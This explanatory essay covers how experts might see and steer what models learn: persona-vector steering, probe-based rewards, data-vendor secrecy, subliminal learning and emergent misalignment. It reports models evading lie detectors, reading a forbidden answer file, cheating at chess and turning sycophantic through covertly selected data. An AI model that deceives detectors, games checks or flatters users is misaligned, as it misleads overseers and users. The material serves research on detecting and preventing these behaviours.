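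Suppose the amount of pirate speech is $z = h_1 + 0.1h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are adjustable numbers that start at zero. In the training texts, $z = 1$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-z)^2$. With a learning rate of 1, ordinary training reaches $z = 1.01$ in one step, almost entirely by raising $h_1$. If software blocks every change to $h_1$, training can still raise $h_2$. Each step then closes 1% of the remaining gap, so $z$ reaches half its target after 69 steps and 99% after 459. In a real network, training can increase pirate speech in many more than two ways.

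The company concludes that it is better to change the training data so that learning the unwanted lesson does not improve the model's performance on them. It calls this "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

*Preventative steering*, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, follows this principle in a surprising way. It supplies the unwanted trait from outside while the model trains. The trait takes the form of a *persona vector*, a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that software can find such a direction from a plain description of the trait. For the trait "evil", the method works like this:

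1. The model answers a set of questions twice, once with instructions to be evil and once with instructions to be helpful.
2. Another language model judges the answers, and the software keeps only the questions where both instructions worked.
3. The software averages the internal numbers at one layer over the words of each kind of answer. The evil average minus the helpful average is the persona vector, $e$.
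4. During fine-tuning, the software adds the vector to the model's internal numbers $h$ at that layer, giving $h + \alpha e$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.
5. After training, it stops adding the vector.

Suppose ordinary training on a dataset would raise a model's evil level from 0 to 3. If the software adds 3 during training, the total already matches the data, so the model's own level stays at 0 and the trait disappears when the software stops adding it. If the software adds 5, training lowers the model's own level to −2.

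*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested the method independently of Anthropic. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on subtly harmful answers in one subject, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. Another language model then judged the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions and to questions from the training subject. The table gives the percentage of answers judged harmful or otherwise misaligned.

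| Training subject | General questions, ordinary training | General questions, with steering | Same subject, ordinary training | Same subject, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Law | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

On general questions, steering reduced the bad answers by an average of 96.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the effect is large for all four subjects.

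The medical row is less reassuring for a doctor, because the steered model still gave bad answers to 30% of the questions. Steering with a vector for "evil" can preserve a model's general character without stopping it from learning false medicine, so the doctor would still have to correct the training data.

Steering also failed badly in a small test with reinforcement learning. A model that solved 66% of school mathematics problems improved to 91% with ordinary training, but stayed at 66% with weak steering and fell to 38% with strong steering. A likely reason is that the model had to write its own answers with the evil vector switched on, whereas fine-tuning supplies the answers.

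Kaczér and colleagues also tried two methods that need no persona vector. *Inoculation prompting* puts the trait in the model's instructions during training, such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant." The instruction then accounts for the bad behaviour, much as the vector does. An expert could write one without special tools, but it worked less well on this model, reducing bad general answers after the medical training only from 19.8% to 9.8%. The other method mixed 5% harmless examples into the training data, chosen because deliberately misaligned models predicted them poorly. It reduced bad general answers by 94.3% on average, almost as much as steering the model's internals, and the researchers judged it the best method overall.

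*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues published in 2025, takes the opposite approach to steering. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe it as ablating, or removing, the model's representation of a concept. The usual way to remove a direction $d$ of length 1 from the internal numbers is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and the direction for pirate speech is (0, 1), ablating that direction leaves (3, 0). The model must then answer without that part of its state, so training can't lower the loss by strengthening it. Deleting a direction from the gradient, by contrast, leaves the concept in the model's state and blocks only one way of changing it. But ablation can remove only directions that somebody has found. If the concept has a second route, like $h_2$ in the earlier example, training can still use it.

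### Adjusting the reward for a concept

Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire tested several such methods on Dolci, a large public preference dataset. Before training, their program groups related features and lets a user browse the groups that differ most between the preferred and rejected answers, along with example prompts. Like Movva and colleagues' list, this previews the lessons, but Bhalla's team also trained a model to check whether the preview was right.

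The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed for patterns across the whole dataset, and 58% for patterns tied to one kind of prompt. The program showed that some preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become worse at refusing such requests.

One way to change a lesson is *reward shaping*, which subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the reward:

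$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows the concept, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. In theory, ideal preference training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the cardiologist's preferred answer gets 1 point for its advice and 0.5 for its lists. Training multiplies its weight by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. If the software subtracts the 0.5 for lists, the factor falls to about 2.7, the same as for the advice alone.

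Reward shaping was the most consistent way to restore refusals of harmful requests in four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. With a larger correction, the developers could also make a model refuse more harmful requests than it had before preference training.

Narrower lessons were harder to isolate. When the researchers targeted one element of style, such as bold type, others, such as tables and emoji, usually changed too. They also tried to stop the model from learning four habits that appeared only with certain prompts, including flattering people who asked about physics and inventing links to sensitive resources. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. A cardiologist who corrects a model for using numbered lists in emergency advice might therefore also remove them from its recipes.

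### A reward from a frozen copy

The most detailed test of Goodfire's programme concerns false statements, or *hallucinations*. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used *probes*, which are small classifiers that detect one property from a model's internal numbers. All the reported results are the company's own.

The researchers had Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion weights, write long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims and checked them using web search. The researchers then trained two probes on Gemma's internal numbers, one to find claims and the other to estimate whether a claim was false.

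When the second probe flags a claim, the software prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes, trained to imitate Gemini's grades, score the retraction or correction. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. Reinforcement learning then trains Gemma to write retractions and corrections that receive a high reward.

During training, a *frozen copy* of Gemma, whose weights stay fixed, processes what the learner writes, and the reward probes read the copy's internal numbers. The learner can therefore get a better score only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own internal numbers.

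The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. But the training accounts for only part of this.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Repairs placed in the text make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| Repairs retract or correct individual claims | 13 |

The last two rows require the probes to keep running when people use the model, so the 58% reduction reflects the checking system as much as what the model learned. Even an untrained Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same detector and with repairs inserted into its text. The detector found 56% of the false claims, and the trained model mishandled 42% of those.

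The model made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it didn't become more accurate by saying less. Its scores on standard tests barely changed. Using the probes to compute rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything. However, Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final answers, so any mistakes it makes consistently would go unnoticed. Prasad and colleagues audited some of the labels by hand.

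More recent work brings the method closer to the radiologist's problem. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a technique that Goodfire unveiled in November 2026. It uses probes to reward a model for how it reaches an answer. In one test, models solving mathematics puzzles could open a file of answers they had been told not to read. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time, and the new technique penalised this. In early tests, the technique also discouraged medical image models from relying on misleading clues. These are again the company's own results, from models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones.

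### Does training on a tool's readings spoil the tool?

An interpretability tool is a useful check because nobody has trained the model to look good on it. If a deception probe finds nothing in a model that was never trained against it, that is some evidence that the model is honest. But if the probe supplies the reward during training, the same result may mean that the model has stopped deceiving people, or that it deceives them in a way the probe can't detect. Both outcomes earn the full reward, and the probe can't distinguish between them.

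Training may also reach the second outcome more easily, because a simple probe reads only one pattern, while a large model has thousands of internal numbers in which to represent the same thing differently. The slow cycle of training and testing has an advantage here because it doesn't reward the model for internals that look good. Losing the probe as a check would be most serious for hidden deception, which a tester can't recognise from the answers and may have no other way to detect.

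*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (Benson, 2026) states the general objection that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Critics call training on such tools "The Most Forbidden Technique".

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning with a lie detector can make a model honest or evasive, depending on how many lies the detector catches and how far the model can move from its starting point. When the detector caught about 70% of lies and the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, about 90% of the trained model's answers were lies that the detector missed. A stronger penalty brought deception down towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the penalty mattered much less.

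Bhalla and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they tried to strengthen refusals by steering the model while it trained on preferred answers. Afterwards, the refusal vector they had used had less effect on the model. A new vector computed from the trained model was also weaker than expected, though to a lesser extent. Steering on the rejected answers instead, to explain away the lesson in the data, preserved the vector better.

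But probes don't always degrade during training, at least for simple behaviours. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that a probe remained useful after preference training but lost some of its ability to detect toxicity after ordinary fine-tuning. Retraining the probes afterwards restored high accuracy in both cases. The models had only about 1 billion weights, though, and toxic language is easy to recognise from the output. Retraining a probe for deception would require fresh examples of the model deceiving people, which a model that deceives successfully would hide.

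### Frozen probes and separate tests

Goodfire's first answer to the objection is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. This blocks the easiest way for the learner to evade the probe, because the learner can affect the internal numbers the probe reads only through the text it writes. After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the learner itself and found that they still identified good repairs about as well as on the frozen copy. The company says the approach has kept working over billions of tokens, or pieces of text, of reinforcement learning.

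A learner could still write a falsehood that the frozen copy treats as true. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that with more training, evading the probe might become easier than learning the right behaviour. They could check for this because Gemini can look up whether a claim is true. A search can't show whether a model has a hidden aim, so success on hallucinations is weaker evidence about that case, which worries critics most.

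Goodfire also suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to run at every step, so they must need little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. A final test happens once, so developers could use slower tools, including AI agents that investigate the model at length. But different tools may miss the same problems. Goodfire notes that the most successful tools so far all rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts. It describes using separate tools, like its other possible solutions, as hypothetical.

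Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath agreed that the methods are immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most powerful models today, according to the host's summary in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

An expert teaching a smaller model can apply the same rule with existing tools. If developers use a probe to stop an X-ray classifier from relying on chest drains, the radiologist can check whether it worked by comparing false alarms on images with and without drains. This check is valid only if nobody used those images or that comparison to guide the training.

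### Experts and the list of lessons

Experts could use better tools for tracing problems. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* recalls that OpenAI's expert testers said a version of ChatGPT felt "off" before its release. That version later proved excessively flattering. Goodfire argues that good tools could have traced the testers' vague impression to specific changes in behaviour and their causes.

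Goodfire's *Our Series B* describes a platform for this kind of work, a "model design environment" that the company uses for its own research and shares with customers, some of whom may be domain experts. In the published experiments, however, researchers and language models made the choices. Gemini decided which claims were false, another language model named the groups of features in Dolci, and Kaczér and colleagues picked the trait "evil". None of these experiments tests whether a doctor or lawyer can read a list of lessons and choose well from it.

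A doctor would also have very little time for each update. Checking a list of only 20 features would take her 15 to 19 minutes at the pace of Kim and colleagues' researchers. The hallucination experiment had 360 training steps, so if each one produced such a list, she would need at least 90 hours to check them all.

Goodfire suggests getting around this by having a language model check every update against written principles to decide what the learner should keep. The doctor could write the principles and inspect a sample of the decisions. But she would depend on a language model to interpret her words, as she does when a verifier applies her rubric.

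## What are the experts who train today's models allowed to see?

An expert can't correct what a model has learned unless someone shows it to her, however good the tools for finding it are. What she sees often depends on two companies, an AI laboratory that decides what to teach its model and a data vendor that hires the experts, divides the work among them and passes the results back to the laboratory.

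### The market for expert judgement

Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI are among the largest vendors. For *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who work for such firms. He explains that models became good at programming partly because software can check whether code works. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so laboratories pay professionals to write the grading criteria. Some contractors write prompts and rubrics, some grade answers against the rubrics, and others write the ideal answer or every step of reasoning that leads to it. Laboratories sometimes want only "stumpers", requests that their current model can't handle.

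Most figures on the size of this market come from the companies. The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026) summarised a Mercor financial document that The Information had obtained. It shows revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, with about 91% from developers of foundation models. By June, revenue was running at $2 billion a year. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced $750 million of new investment at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue, according to a Fast Company report cited in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn by training AI.

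Mercor also claims to pay out more than $4 million a day. This is plausible, since contractors get about two thirds of its revenue, or $3.7 million a day at June's rate. Foody's claim that more than five million experts are "getting paid to train frontier AI models" is harder to believe, because $4 million a day would give each of them 80 cents. He told Fast Company that the network had over 100,000 people, and Dzieza reports the company's figure of about 30,000 working in a given week. The five million may include everyone who has ever signed up.

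The National's *An Oxford Economics report* (2025) forecasts that the wider US market will reach $19 billion by 2030 and reports that nearly 200,000 people earned money from data annotation. Scale AI commissioned the study. Pay varies widely. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, while Dagens PS puts the average for all AI trainers at $31, so evidence about general raters may not apply to specialists.

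### What hired experts say they know

Katya, a former journalist who wrote rubrics for Mercor, told Dzieza that her managers spoke only of "the client" and never said whose model she was training or why. Dzieza describes this secrecy as standard practice, along with codenames for projects. Contractors who discover the client's identity are not allowed to tell anyone, including their colleagues. One Mercor agreement allows contractors to describe their work only in general terms, such as providing expertise in a field to improve models for "a top AI lab".

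The same rules apply at other vendors. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Scale AI's Outlier platform and its competitors. Outlier gave projects names such as Jellyfish Rubrics and forbade workers to discuss who the client might be. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, reports that data workers often don't know whether a person or an AI agent assesses what they submit.

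This secrecy is well documented, both in interviews from several platforms and in the wording of a contract, but it is not universal. Contractors on one large Mercor project knew they were tagging Instagram videos for Meta. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a search rater employed by the vendor Telus says he compares results from two versions of Google's search algorithm.

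Many experts see a model's outputs, especially if their job is to make it fail, and this gives them some idea of what it has learned overall. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to find one request that the models couldn't handle. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems that he expects no model to solve for two years, but the latest ChatGPT solves them in half an hour. Neither man can tell whether his work contributed, because the improvement could have come from other people's data or from a larger model.

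Vendors can also divide a job so that an expert doesn't see the model's outputs. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker who writes tasks for Mercor based on fictional families. Her team has 40 contractors, but a different team reviews the model's answers, so she may never find out if the model misreads one of her cases. Kozak isn't complaining, since 20 hours of this work pay her as much as 40 hours at her school district.

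The work doesn't have to be divided this way. For *ProfBench* (2025), a set of 80 professional tasks for testing models, a vendor managed 38 experts, and each was expected to devise a task, write its rubric, and judge the answers. An expert who does all three can notice when a bad answer meets all her criteria and fix the rubric.

Experts get the least information about what their feedback changed. People across the industry described the same cycle to Dzieza. A laboratory finds that its model is weak at chemistry, for example, so a vendor hires chemists to produce a batch of data. Work then stops while the laboratory tests how the data affects the model, after which it may order more, ask for something different or end the project. The laboratory therefore has some measure of what the chemists taught the model, but the chemists learn only whether there is more work. Their managers may know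 little more. "They want to keep us in the dark," a senior employee of one vendor said of the laboratories.

### How far to trust the testimony

Confidentiality makes these accounts hard to check. Most of Dzieza's interviewees used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* also withholds one contractor's name because her contract has confidentiality clauses. She says a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. Nearly every Mercor worker told Dzieza about similarly shrinking deadlines, but an outsider can't verify the details of the contractor's project.

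In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of 160 US data workers said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Some interviewees were frustrated that they couldn't give more nuanced feedback. But a union and an advocacy group ran the survey and recruited people through social media and worker networks, so dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to respond. Respondents' median pay was $15 an hour, which suggests that few were doctors or lawyers.

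Some of the most serious claims rest on one person's case. A lawsuit filed in December 2025 alleges that a man accepted a Mercor project without knowing that he would have to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and that he then risked losing access to work if he refused. The alleged lack of warning fits a wider problem. *Locating Risk* (2025), based on interviews with 23 people who design such tasks, reports that they have no standard procedure for telling workers about risks to their well-being.

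The companies have barely explained why experts know so little. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. This explains why a project might stop, but not why its contributors never hear the result. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch's accusations about pay but didn't answer its specific questions. Appen, another vendor, didn't answer when Tech Policy Press asked about the purpose and clients of certain projects. In a statement quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic says that data platforms are responsible for engaging and managing the people who work on its projects.

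### Protecting trade secrets

Vendors hide the client and the purpose of a task to protect the client's trade secrets, according to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*. The concern is reasonable, because a rival that heard a laboratory had suddenly hired 500 organic chemists could guess where the laboratory's model was weak. Other contractors' rubrics and a detailed account of the model's internals are also valuable.

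Some of the data is also private. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive information. A contractor who reads such conversations should have to keep them confidential, and there are good reasons to show her only what she needs.

But trade secrets are a poor reason to hide the purpose of a task. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* gives the example of instructions to label clothing that a person might wear, which leave unclear whether to include a suit of armour or clothes reflected in a mirror. A labeller who knew that the model was for an online clothes shop could decide sensibly. Similarly, a cardiologist needs to know whether an answer about chest pain is for patients or for other doctors, and the vendor can tell her this without naming the client.

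Contractors have already signed confidentiality agreements. If a laboratory relies on an agreement to stop a chemist from revealing her tasks, the same agreement could cover a short report on whether the model learned from those tasks. The laboratory might reasonably object that every extra disclosure raises the risk of a leak, particularly with thousands of contractors on a project.

Secrecy also gives laboratories "pricing power", according to Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s. He told Dzieza that workers who can't prove what they have done can't demand what they are worth. Vendors are in a weak position to ask for more openness. Tech Policy Press cites one vendor that got 48% of its profits from a single big technology company.

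### Keeping judgements independent

Hiding where an answer came from can improve an expert's judgement. In *SurveyLens* (2026), specialists compared pairs of AI-written literature surveys in their own fields, with the names of the systems and any details that could reveal them removed. Otherwise, an expert might favour an answer because she admired the company behind it. The anchoring that Ghai and colleagues observed is a reason to also hide the model's own verdict and explanation until the expert has given hers.

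Once an expert has recorded her judgement, showing her more can't bias it. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three graders wrote their own rubrics and scored the answers before they saw a rubric and score produced by software. They found all the automated rubrics and 96% of the automated scores at least mainly acceptable. In the one case where a grader rejected a score, the graders' own marks had ranged from 0% to 100%, so showing them the software's score drew attention to a disagreement among the experts.

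Experts can also judge independently when they know the purpose of the work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) told its annotators in advance about the tasks, workload, pay and research use of the labels. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of how to recover a language model's instructions from its internal numbers, annotators knew that their labels would calibrate a rubric and an AI judge. Both were research projects, though, with fewer commercial secrets to protect.

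### Preventing manipulation

An expert who can see how her feedback changes a model could also use that information to corrupt the model. Suppose a drug company secretly pays a doctor to write rubrics that favour its product. If she could see the effect of each rubric separately, she would soon learn which wording worked best.

Ordinary cheating is a more common concern. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI (*Job seekers find a new source of income*). One of Dzieza's interviewees had to write requests that a model would fail to answer correctly, and the time allowed fell from eight hours to three and a half. She asked chatbots for help, then had another one make the result sound more human. According to SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, crowdwork platforms pay for a task only if the client approves it, so workers have a strong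 incentive to learn what gets approved. Details of the fraud checks could help them cheat, and leaked test questions could end up in a model's training data.

These are good reasons to hide the checks and the effect of single items, but they apply much less to a summary of a whole batch. Suppose 200 doctors write 4,000 rubrics, and afterwards the model asks about allergies in 70% of conversations about new drugs, up from 40%. The doctors could see from this that the model had learned something they wanted to teach it, but a manipulator among them could learn almost nothing about which of her 20 rubrics had worked.

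The table sets the reasons for secrecy against the five things an expert might see.

| What the expert might see | Best reason to withhold it | What she could still see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Trade secrets and users' privacy | Her own items and the changes reviewers made to them |
| Outputs | Bias towards a known model | Answers without the model's name |
| Reasons for one output | Anchoring | The reasons, after she has given her own |
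| What the model has learned overall | Trade secrets and hidden test questions | A summary of its strengths and errors in her subject |
| What her feedback changed | Manipulation | Results before and after a whole batch |

Nothing in the last column reveals the client. The last row would probably be the easiest to provide, because laboratories already test how a batch affects the model. The result would still need careful wording, because other data in the same training run could also have improved the score.

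### Working beside the engineers

Experts on the development team can see far more. For example, the physicians who edited medical risk models with GAM Changer could inspect every curve in a model and see which patients an edit affected. A cardiologist who writes rubrics through a vendor usually has no comparable access.

Part of the difference is technical, since nobody can print a large language model as a set of curves. But an expert's place in the organisation also matters. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes Khaleda Khan, who spent six months at xAI training its chatbot, Grok. She knew which model she was teaching, and spent much of her time tracing how it had reached an answer and correcting it when it made up facts. Another journalist, Bettina Blass, spent a year and a half with a German start-up on a tool that turns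 press releases into news articles. She wrote the tool's rules and could explain each one by what a news article is supposed to do.

These are individual accounts, and Blass wrote instructions for a model instead of training its weights. They show that a company can let an expert know what she is working on, even when the model is a major commercial product, but they don't show that insiders teach better.

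### Whom transparency law serves

The detailed transparency duties in the EU's AI Act mostly serve people who use a model or are affected by its decisions. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to give *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems, enough information to interpret the outputs. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that people can oversee them during use. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

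Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers data annotation and labelling, and developers must describe their labelling procedures in technical documents for the authorities. Developers of general-purpose models must also document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. A doctor who wrote rubrics for training a model has no right under these provisions to see what the model learned from them.

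EU law gives hired experts more right to an explanation of the software that judges them than of the models they train. The EU's AI Act treats AI systems for recruiting and evaluating workers as high-risk, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. If a doctor in Paris were rejected because of Mercor's AI interviewer, she might eventually be able to demand an explanation of its role, but she would have no similar right concerning the model she had hoped to teach. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states must adopt into national law by 2 December 2026, adds a right to an explanation when automated systems help decide to suspend a worker's account or refuse payment. That could help people on Surge AI's platform, who often learn they have lost their work only when they find their task list empty.

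European data protection law partly limits this secrecy by giving people access to the personal data an organisation holds about them. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) analyses employment contracts obtained through this right. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. By analogy, an expert might be able to obtain her own submissions and the reviewers' remarks, but not a model's scores before and after training, because those aren't data about her.

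In the six months before Dzieza's article, workers filed three class actions in California accusing Mercor of wrongly classifying them as independent contractors. If they win, they could get overtime pay and breaks, but they would not get to see the models they train.

Guidance on medical devices comes closest to recognising that experts teach the model. In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten guiding principles for machine learning in these devices. One calls for expertise from several disciplines throughout a product's life, and another calls for clear information for users. The principles are not binding, and they don't specify what each expert who contributes should see. A manufacturer could follow the principle on expertise by putting two radiologists on its design team while 50 others label the X-rays through a vendor and never see the model.

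## What can training data teach that an expert reading it will miss?

A laboratory can share training data with an expert without opening up the model, but two discoveries from 2025 show that a doctor could read every item and still be wrong about what the model will learn. In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait from data in which no reader can find it. In *emergent misalignment*, an expert can see every flaw in the data, but the model also starts to behave badly on subjects that don't appear in the data.

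### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning with two copies of the same language model, a source model and a learner. The experiment works like this:

1. The researchers instruct the source model to love an animal, such as cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Software discards any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
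4. The researchers fine-tune the learner on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the learner to name its favourite animal, phrasing the question in many ways.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, ran this experiment with a model of about 7 billion weights and 25,800 lists from a source model that favored cats. When they trained only a very small *adapter*, an add-on that can change the model in few ways, the learner named the cat 87% of the time. When they trained all the weights on the same lists, it named the cat 3% of the time. The lists alone therefore don't determine what a model learns from them.

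Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues looked for the trait in the data by asking other language models to judge the lists and by putting examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. Neither method revealed the animal. Shuffling the numbers within the answers destroyed the effect, so a tally of which numbers appear most often would not reveal the animal either.

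The effect also depended on the models sharing a starting point. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preference for owls passed between models built from the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behaviour through worked solutions to school mathematics problems. A mathematician could check every line of those solutions without learning anything about the misalignment.

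### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the two models start with the same weights, one small enough training step on any text the source model writes, whatever its subject, moves the learner's weights towards the source model's.

The idea is easiest to see with squared error. Let $d$ be the small change in weights that gave the source model its trait, and let $J$ be the table that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes. The source model's outputs then differ from the learner's by about $Jd$. Training the learner to copy them, with learning rate $\eta$, changes its weights by $\eta J^\top J d$. The overlap between this change and the source model's own change is

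$$d \cdot (\eta J^\top J d) = \eta\,\|Jd\|^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the learner never moves away from the source model. If $d$ taught a love of cats, a step in roughly the same direction teaches the learner some of it too.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, that both start at 0. The first sets the strength of its preference for cats, and its answer to a number question is $0.5w_1 + w_2$. Training the source model to prefer cats raises its $w_1$ to 1, so its answer becomes 0.5. We then train the learner, which starts with both weights at 0, to give that answer. One step with a learning rate of 0.8 raises its $w_1$ to 0.2 and its $w_2$ to 0.4, so it now answers 0.5 and also has a slight preference for cats. If a different model computes its answer as $-0.5w_1 + w_2$, the same training lowers its $w_1$ to −0.2, which reduces its preference for cats.

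The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a longer run on a small network for handwritten digits. The source network had learned to recognise digits, but it also had three spare, untrained outputs. The learner saw only images of random noise and copied only the spare outputs. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

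At each step, the researchers compared the direction of the update with the direction that would improve digit recognition. The similarity averaged only 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means identical, but it was positive on 78% of the steps. When they removed this overlap from the updates, accuracy fell to 10%, although the learner copied the spare outputs just as well.

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, used a similar network to show that the two models' weights must also stay close. A source network trained with a much higher learning rate still recognised 95% of digits, but its learner did no better than guessing, because the source network's weights had moved too far from the starting weights the two networks shared.

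Researchers still disagree about what links cats to particular numbers in a language model. It may be a meaningful association, such as the number nine and a cat's nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the weights of both copies of the model. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but it made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This suggests the link is largely an accident of the model's weights, so knowing a lot about cats or numbers wouldn't help a reader find it.

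### More than a favourite animal

Some researchers have doubted that the effect matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was weak with very small and very large adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that it was a side effect of LoRA, the usual way of training adapters. But they used the same learning rate for every adapter size. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest adapters passed on the preference most strongly. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also passed it on strongly.

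Other traits can spread in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues tried three that are more complicated than a favourite animal.

| Trait of the source model | Data for the learner | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters accurately | 11,000 answers to unrelated requests | 44.1% of counts correct | 26.6% after training on the original model's answers |
| Answers in French when a prompt contains a woman's name | 90,000 number lists | French in 23.5% of cases | 0.0% when the prompt contains a man's name |
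| Cheats at a chess task | 100,000 number lists | Cheats in 58.3% of games | At most 7.3% after training on numbers from source models without the trait |

The French habit is especially hard to test for because it shows only when a woman's name appears. However, the learners in the last two rows were trained to match the source model's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than the text alone. The letter-counting learner was trained only on ordinary text.

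### Correct votes, selected for a purpose

Preference data can carry a hidden lesson even if nobody changes a single vote. Aden-Ali and colleagues showed this in 2026 with a method called *logit-linear selection*. It gives a model an instruction, such as "always agree with the user", and measures how much the instruction raises the model's preference for the answer that won the vote. For prompt $p$, winning answer $a$, losing answer $b$ and instruction $s$, the score is

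$$w = \log\frac{\Pr(a \mid p, s)}{\Pr(b \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{\Pr(a \mid p)}{\Pr(b \mid p)}$$

If the model assigns the winning answer twice the probability of the losing one without the instruction and six times the probability with it, the score is $\log 6 - \log 2$, or about 1.1. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used it with an instruction to flatter the user to pick 25,000 of 740,000 existing pairs. Five models trained on those pairs all became more likely to change their factual answers to suit the user. Four of them were unrelated to the model that chose the pairs, so the effect doesn't depend on the models sharing a starting point.

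A doctor whose votes went through such a filter could check every remaining pair and find her judgement recorded correctly. She would notice the problem only if she knew which pairs the filter had left out and why.

### Flaws that an expert can see

In emergent misalignment, by contrast, nothing in the data is hidden. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code. A security engineer could identify the vulnerabilities in such code and predict that the model would write more of it. But the model also became broadly misaligned, giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

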